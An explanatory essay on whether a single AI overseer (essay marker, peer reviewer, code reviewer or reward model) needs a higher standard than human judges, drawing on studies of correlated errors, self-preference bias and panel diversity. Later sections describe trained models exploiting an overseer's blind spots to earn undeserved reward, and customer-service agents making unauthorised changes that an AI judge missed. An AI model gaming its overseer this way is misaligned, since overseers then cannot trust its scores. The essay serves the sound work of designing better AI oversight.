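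The AI marks also bunched towards the middle. On average, every model marked essays with an official mark of 75 several points lower, and essays with an official mark of 50 several points higher. Telling the models about this tendency didn't remove it, and neither did combining their marks. The AI marks rose with an essay's length, range of vocabulary and sentence complexity, while the official marks hardly depended on any of these.

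The researchers concluded that none of the systems was good enough to use as a marker. The University of Cambridge's announcement of the results (2026) suggests using AI as a "second pair of eyes" that flags essays for another look when its mark is far from the lecturer's, while a person still decides the final mark. Other researchers have found a different bias, with AI tools typically awarding higher marks than people do, according to Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026).

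### How often two lecturers would agree

The AI agreed with the official mark on half of the essays, but a second lecturer might not do much better. OpRaise had one official mark for each essay, so it couldn't measure how often two of these lecturers would have agreed. The researchers say that agreement between human markers is often only moderate. At Cambridge, the AI's agreement with the official marks was close to what they would expect between two people, but it was lower at the other two universities.

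An example shows how much agreement to expect. Suppose that essays deserve an average of 62, with a standard deviation of 6, and that each lecturer's mark misses the deserved one by a random error with a standard deviation of 4. If all of these vary in the usual bell-shaped way:

| Pair of markers | Correlation | Same degree class |
|---|---|---|
| Two lecturers | 0.69 | 57% |
| A lecturer and a flawless marker | 0.83 | 69% |

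So a flawless marker would disagree with a lecturer about the class of nearly a third of the essays. With lecturers like these, the AI's 63 percent at Cambridge would meet the typical standard, and its 35 percent at Manchester Metropolitan would fall far below it. Real lecturers may be more or less consistent, so a university would need to check by having a second lecturer mark a sample of essays without seeing the first mark.

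Some of the bunching could also come from the lecturers' random errors. An essay with an official mark of 75 was probably marked too high. In the example, essays that a lecturer marks at 75 deserve 71 on average, so a flawless marker would seem to undervalue them by 4 points. Its marks would be only 83 percent as spread out as the lecturers'.

In OpRaise's results, the spread of the AI marks was 47 to 82 percent of the spread of the official marks, depending on the model and university. Lecturers' errors might explain the 82 percent figure, but they are unlikely to explain the 47 percent figure, because that would require more than three-quarters of the variation in the official marks to be noise. At least some of the models give very high or low marks too rarely, which hurts students whose work is unusually good.

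### Why reviews and marks give different answers

The difference in tasks explains some of the contrast. A reviewer can choose which problems to raise, while a marker has to place every essay on a scale, including the best and worst. The scale also depends on local marking habits that a model may not know, which could be one reason the same models did so much better at Cambridge than at Manchester Metropolitan.

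The studies also used the human work differently. Kim and colleagues, like King and Worthington, had a third party judge human and AI reviews side by side, so an AI review could come out ahead. OpRaise scored the AI marks by their distance from the official ones, so the AI marks could at best match them.

Changing the method can change the conclusion. If Kim and colleagues had scored GPT-5.2 and the other models by how many of a referee's points they reproduced, each would have got about 27 percent and seemed to do badly, even though another referee would have got about 26 percent. Likewise, if OpRaise had asked independent lecturers to choose between the AI mark and the official mark for each essay, the AI might have looked better than it does when judged by its agreement rate, though probably not at Manchester Metropolitan.

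The evidence that AI equals or beats the best people therefore concerns written advice. King and Worthington didn't test whether authors improved their papers after reading the reviews, or whether an AI could choose which papers a journal should publish. Turner accepts that AI may now advise well but wants an accountable editor to decide what to publish, because that involves judging what a field should read. Turner also cites the psychologist and journal editor Paul Bloom, who argues that the fair comparison is with the median reviewer, who is tired, overworked and unpaid. A journal that agreed with Bloom would already have good reason to use AI reviews, however good the best paid reviewers are.

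The question should be easier to settle for code review, because software faults eventually become apparent. Meta's figures for RADAR don't settle it, since the system handles only lower-risk changes. A company could take the changes its AI reviewer rates as safe, send a random half to human reviewers, and compare how many approved changes in each half engineers later had to reverse. To test the AI against the best human standard, it would send that half to its most skilled reviewers. It would also need to count the sound changes each side rejected, because a reviewer can avoid most reversals by approving very little.

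### Stronger models

Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, and the newest models OpRaise used date from roughly the same period. Developers have since released stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Better models should lose track of long papers less often. Their grasp of what is normal in a small subfield may improve more slowly, because much of that knowledge is never published.

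Kim and colleagues built an automated benchmark from their scientists' ratings to track this progress. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 50.5 percent on it, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 48.5 percent and GPT-5.4 41.4 percent. The scale differs from the one in the main study, so these scores don't show whether newer models have moved further ahead of the referees. They suggest that AI reviewers could still improve a lot.

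Tests of essay marking may show less progress even if the models get better, as happened on MT-Bench. If a university repeated OpRaise's test with a newer model, and the model scored close to the 69 percent that a flawless marker gets in the example, the university would need more accurate human marks to measure further improvement.

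## Whether one overseer needs a higher standard than a person

Suppose 1,000 people mark an exam, each taking an equal share of the essays. Each marker is a little generous or a little harsh, and their biases are independent, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The biases mostly cancel out, so the average mark across all essays will typically be off by only about 0.09 points (3 / √1,000). If one AI judge marks every essay instead, with a bias drawn from the same distribution, the average mark will typically be off by about 3 points.

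If one AI judge replaces 1,000 markers and is as accurate as a typical marker, it meets the typical standard, and each student's mark is no more likely to be wrong than before. Whether the change does harm depends on what the marks are for. If the students are competing only with each other for a fixed number of places, a shift that affects everyone equally doesn't change who gets a place, and one marker is fairer than 1,000. If they need a fixed pass mark, a harsh AI judge could fail hundreds who deserved to pass.

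A bias against one kind of work is harder to excuse in a single AI overseer than in one person among many. Only some human markers dislike informal English, so a student who writes informally will lose marks for it on only some essays. If a single AI judge dislikes it, that student will lose marks every time. Second chances are also less useful when the same AI makes every decision. If three journals each wrongly reject 30 percent of sound papers, and their mistakes are independent, all three will reject only 2.7 percent of sound papers. If the journals all rely on the same AI reviewer, and it always gives a paper the same verdict, all three will reject 30 percent.

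Human markers aren't fully independent, of course, since they attend the same training and read the same marking guide. A standard formula converts *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent judges:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

If a ninth of the variance in the markers' biases comes from something they all share, ρ is 0.11, and averaging the 1,000 markers reduces error only as much as averaging about nine independent ones. The average mark is then typically off by 1 point. That is a third of the AI judge's 3 points, whereas with independent biases it would be less than a thirtieth. So the case for a higher standard depends on how much AI judges' errors have in common, compared with people's.

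### Sharing mistakes with the model under review

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine AI judges decide, without an answer key, whether 39 models had answered exam questions correctly. They also measured how much each judge's own answers overlapped with each model's, beyond the overlap expected by chance given the two models' accuracy. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble each other, but after adjusting for accuracy it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67 percent of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 percent and Llama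 3.1 70B scored 51 percent.

A judge can produce this pattern without favouring related models. If it shares an error with the model it is judging, it will mark the wrong answer as correct.

The problem may get worse as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The researchers don't know why, though question difficulty explained little of the trend. The evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice tests of models that are now old.

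Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested whether 20 models favoured their own answers, using pairs of answers that two other AI judges had rated almost equally good. They showed each pair in both orders, counted how often a model chose its own answer both times, and compared this with how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. More capable models weren't reliably fairer. LongCat-Flash-Chat, at one extreme, chose its own answer 74 percent of the time, against a baseline of 43 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19 percent of the time, against a baseline of 42 percent.

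*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a later study of medical answers, found a more uniform bias. All eight judges favoured their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher out of eight than the other judges did. The two studies used different models, questions and measures, so it's unclear how general self-preference is. Self-preference is also hard to measure, because a good model may prefer its own answer for good reasons. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early studies often failed to separate justified preference from bias. Using a sibling model as the judge may not remove the bias. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which covers models that can process images, judges favoured the related model in nine of 12 pairings within the Qwen family.

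### Whether a panel of different models helps

A developer who uses several models may still not recover the variety of human judgement. The AI peer reviewers in the study of *Nature* papers came from three companies, but about 21 percent of pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with about 3 percent for two human referees.

The difference in review length exaggerates this gap. The AI reviews averaged about four criticisms and the human reviews about nine. If two reviewers each list four points and share one, 1 of the 16 possible pairs of points matches, or 6 percent. If they each list nine and share two, only 2 of 81 pairs match, or 2.5 percent, although the reviewers share about the same fraction of their points. But the AI reviewers still repeated each other more. At these average lengths, 21 percent means three or four matches between lists of four, while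 3 percent means two or three matches between lists of nine. Many of the repeated criticisms were correct, so the repetition is better evidence of lost variety than of shared mistakes.

Kohli (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families for shared mistakes, using three sets of questions about how sentences relate to each other. By the formula above, the nine votes were worth 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes. On one set of 1,000 questions, all nine judges were wrong together 51 times, whereas independent judges would have been wrong together less than once. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on that set and better on the other two. Kohli puts the comparable figure for human annotators at 4.0 to 5.8 votes, so people also shared errors, but considerably fewer.

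*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a similar test with newer models. The table shows the results on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench.

| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
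| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Using judges from three different companies made the panel almost no more independent. Adding the five small open models to the six leading ones increased independence more, because the two groups tended to make different mistakes, and it raised the vote's accuracy from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. The three-company panel alone was still more accurate. On a second dataset, about safety, adding the open models raised accuracy from 67.3 to 71.3 percent, the highest of any panel.

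Wrong reference labels could account for part of the 0.56. Suppose three judges are each right 95 percent of the time and err independently, but 3 percent of the labels are wrong. Where a label is wrong, the judges who answer correctly will all seem to make the same mistake. The judges' errors will then appear to have a correlation of 0.33, and each judge will appear to be right about 92 percent of the time. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors made little difference to the correlation among their open models, but those models make so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong labels hardly matter. In Kohli's study the labels were the majority votes of 100 people, which can also be wrong.

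Using different models therefore restores some variety, but much less than you would expect from the number of models. Keeping people on the panel probably works better, because the AI reviewers that Kim and colleagues tested made the same points as a human referee only slightly more often than another human referee did.

### The case for holding one overseer to the same standard

An AI judge's bias is easier to correct than the biases of 1,000 people. Suppose a university has a trusted panel re-mark 100 essays that the AI judge has marked, and the gap between the two marks has a standard deviation of 6 points. The average gap estimates the judge's bias with a standard error of 0.6 points, and the university can subtract that average from every mark the judge gives. This leaves a typical bias of 0.6 points in each student's mark, compared with 3 from a human marker. Correcting 1,000 human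 markers the same way would require re-marking 100,000 essays.

The cohort's average mark would still be less accurate than with 1,000 independent markers. To reduce its error to 0.09 points, the panel would have to re-mark about 4,000 essays, which a national exam board could afford.

Other corrections also apply to every judgment at once. Yang and colleagues asked four of their most biased models to compare answers on five qualities before choosing a winner. This reduced self-preference by 31.5 percent on average, although more than half of the improvement came from one model. If somebody discovers a fault after the results are out, the university can fix the judge and run it again on every essay, which it can't do with 1,000 people who have gone home.

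An audit finds only the errors that turn up in the sample. If the judge badly misreads one kind of essay, and one essay in 1,000 is of that kind, a random sample of 100 has about a 90 percent chance of containing none. A new version of the judge may have different faults, so testing the judge once isn't enough.

Waiting for a near-perfect overseer also does harm, because people with worse judgment keep doing the job in the meantime. The best-known estimate of this kind of harm is about self-driving cars. It comes from a report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, cited in *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021). The report estimated that allowing the cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they were nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years. Part of the gain would come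 from the cars improving faster, because driving on real roads produces data about their failures.

### The careful and competent driver

British lawmakers have had to choose a human standard for software that could replace millions of drivers. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles*, requires the government to draw up principles that aim for safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". "Careful and competent" was already the legal benchmark for human driving, according to the government's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

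The government published its draft principles in June 2026 in the consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). According to the consultation, the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer than the average driver. The draft adopts the careful and competent driver as the minimum. The government argues that this is already a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. It decided against a higher minimum because nobody had a measurable definition of one and the extra requirements would probably delay the safety benefits.

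The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and the government does not seem to have published a final version since. The transport industry body ITS UK backed the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

This standard describes how a person ought to do the job, not how people do it on average. In peer review, it would mean a referee who knows the field, reads the whole paper and isn't rushed. That is a higher standard than the typical one, but it doesn't require the best referee in the world. Developers could measure it by seeing how well ordinary qualified people do the job when they are paid properly and given enough time.

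The draft standard does not change with the number of cars running the same software, but other parts of the scheme deal with risks across the fleet. The Act aims for safer roads overall, and ministers must report every year on the cars' performance. One of the ten draft principles is that the cars should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. A car that was safer on average but more dangerous to cyclists would fall short of that principle.

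### How safe people want the machine to be

Many people want more than the draft requires. Shariff and colleagues asked Americans how safely they drove and how safe a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. The median driver claimed to be safer than 76 percent of drivers. People who rated themselves more highly also demanded more of the car. That makes sense if they are right, because a very safe driver would be no safer in a car that is only slightly better than average. But half of all drivers are below the median, so many of the people who rated themselves highly must be wrong.

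Overconfidence doesn't fully explain why people demand more of self-driving cars than of human drivers. In a later experiment, participants on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79 percent of drivers, but a human driver to be safer than only 68 percent. When the researchers told some participants that most people overrate themselves, those participants lowered their opinion of their own driving and demanded less of human drivers, but not detectably less of self-driving cars. The questions were hypothetical, and most participants had never ridden in a self-driving car, so they may behave differently when one arrives.

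Experts who set the standard for an AI overseer may overrate their own judgement in the same way. A developer can check this by having them judge items with known answers before they set the standard. Holding machines to a higher standard than people may still be reasonable, because a fault in self-driving software could endanger the passengers of every taxi that uses it, while a fault in one human driver endangers only that driver's passengers.

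### Errors that nobody counts

Regulators can track how often driverless cars crash and act if the figures get worse. The consultation cites research by Waymo, a US driverless taxi company, which found that its cars had 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025. Even so, the government refused to set a numerical target, because it would have too little data when it had to authorise a car, and crash figures arrive only afterwards.

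RAND's argument for early adoption is weaker for AI oversight, because many errors never come to light and an overseer doesn't improve with use if nobody finds out when it was wrong. If an AI reviewer approves code with a security hole, the company may learn of it only when somebody attacks. If it rejects a sound paper, the author may give up, and the mistake goes unnoticed. When a reward model overrates confident answers, the error spreads through another model's behaviour, and no single decision stands out as a mistake.

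A model in training also shifts towards whatever its overseer wrongly rewards, whereas traffic doesn't adapt to exploit a car's weaknesses. A misleading style of answer that fools one human annotator in ten earns an undeserved reward a tenth of the time, but one that fools the only overseer can earn it every time. This is probably the best reason to hold a single overseer to a higher standard than a person, and it applies mainly to training.

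### What a higher standard could require

Raising the required average accuracy is a clumsy response to these problems, because an overseer that is right 95 percent of the time can still make all its mistakes on one kind of work.

A developer could instead limit the worst errors. For the exam, that might mean no identifiable kind of essay gets marks more than 2 points off on average. For code review, it might mean a maximum rate of missed security holes. Stricter limits take more tests to verify. If the overseer catches all of 300 planted holes, the developer can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 holes of that kind. To be equally confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, the developer needs to plant about 3,000 holes and see it catch them all.

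The developer could also require the overseer to be independent of the model it reviews. To test this, the developer could collect wrong answers from that model and from unrelated models of similar ability, then compare how often the overseer accepts each. If it accepts 30 percent of the first model's mistakes and 15 percent of the others', it probably shares some of that model's blind spots. The overseer also needs to be accurate. The small open models in Hossain and colleagues' study made fairly independent errors but were right only 66 percent of the time, so they would be more useful for flagging disputed verdicts than for replacing the main judge.

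People affected by a verdict could be allowed to appeal to a person, or to a system that makes different mistakes. Asking the same judge again achieves little. In Im's study of customer-service agents, the main AI judge almost always gave the same verdict twice, although it missed every unauthorised change that the annotators had found. If an AI judge wrongly failed 500 students, 60 percent of them appealed, and the human reviewer corrected 80 percent of those cases, 240 students would have their results corrected.

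Appeals correct only the errors that somebody has a reason to complain about. Students who wrongly passed won't appeal, so the university also has to re-mark a random sample of passes. In training there is usually nobody to complain, so the developer has to look for errors. A good place to start is the answers the overseer scored highest, because a model that has learned to exploit the overseer will produce answers that score highly.
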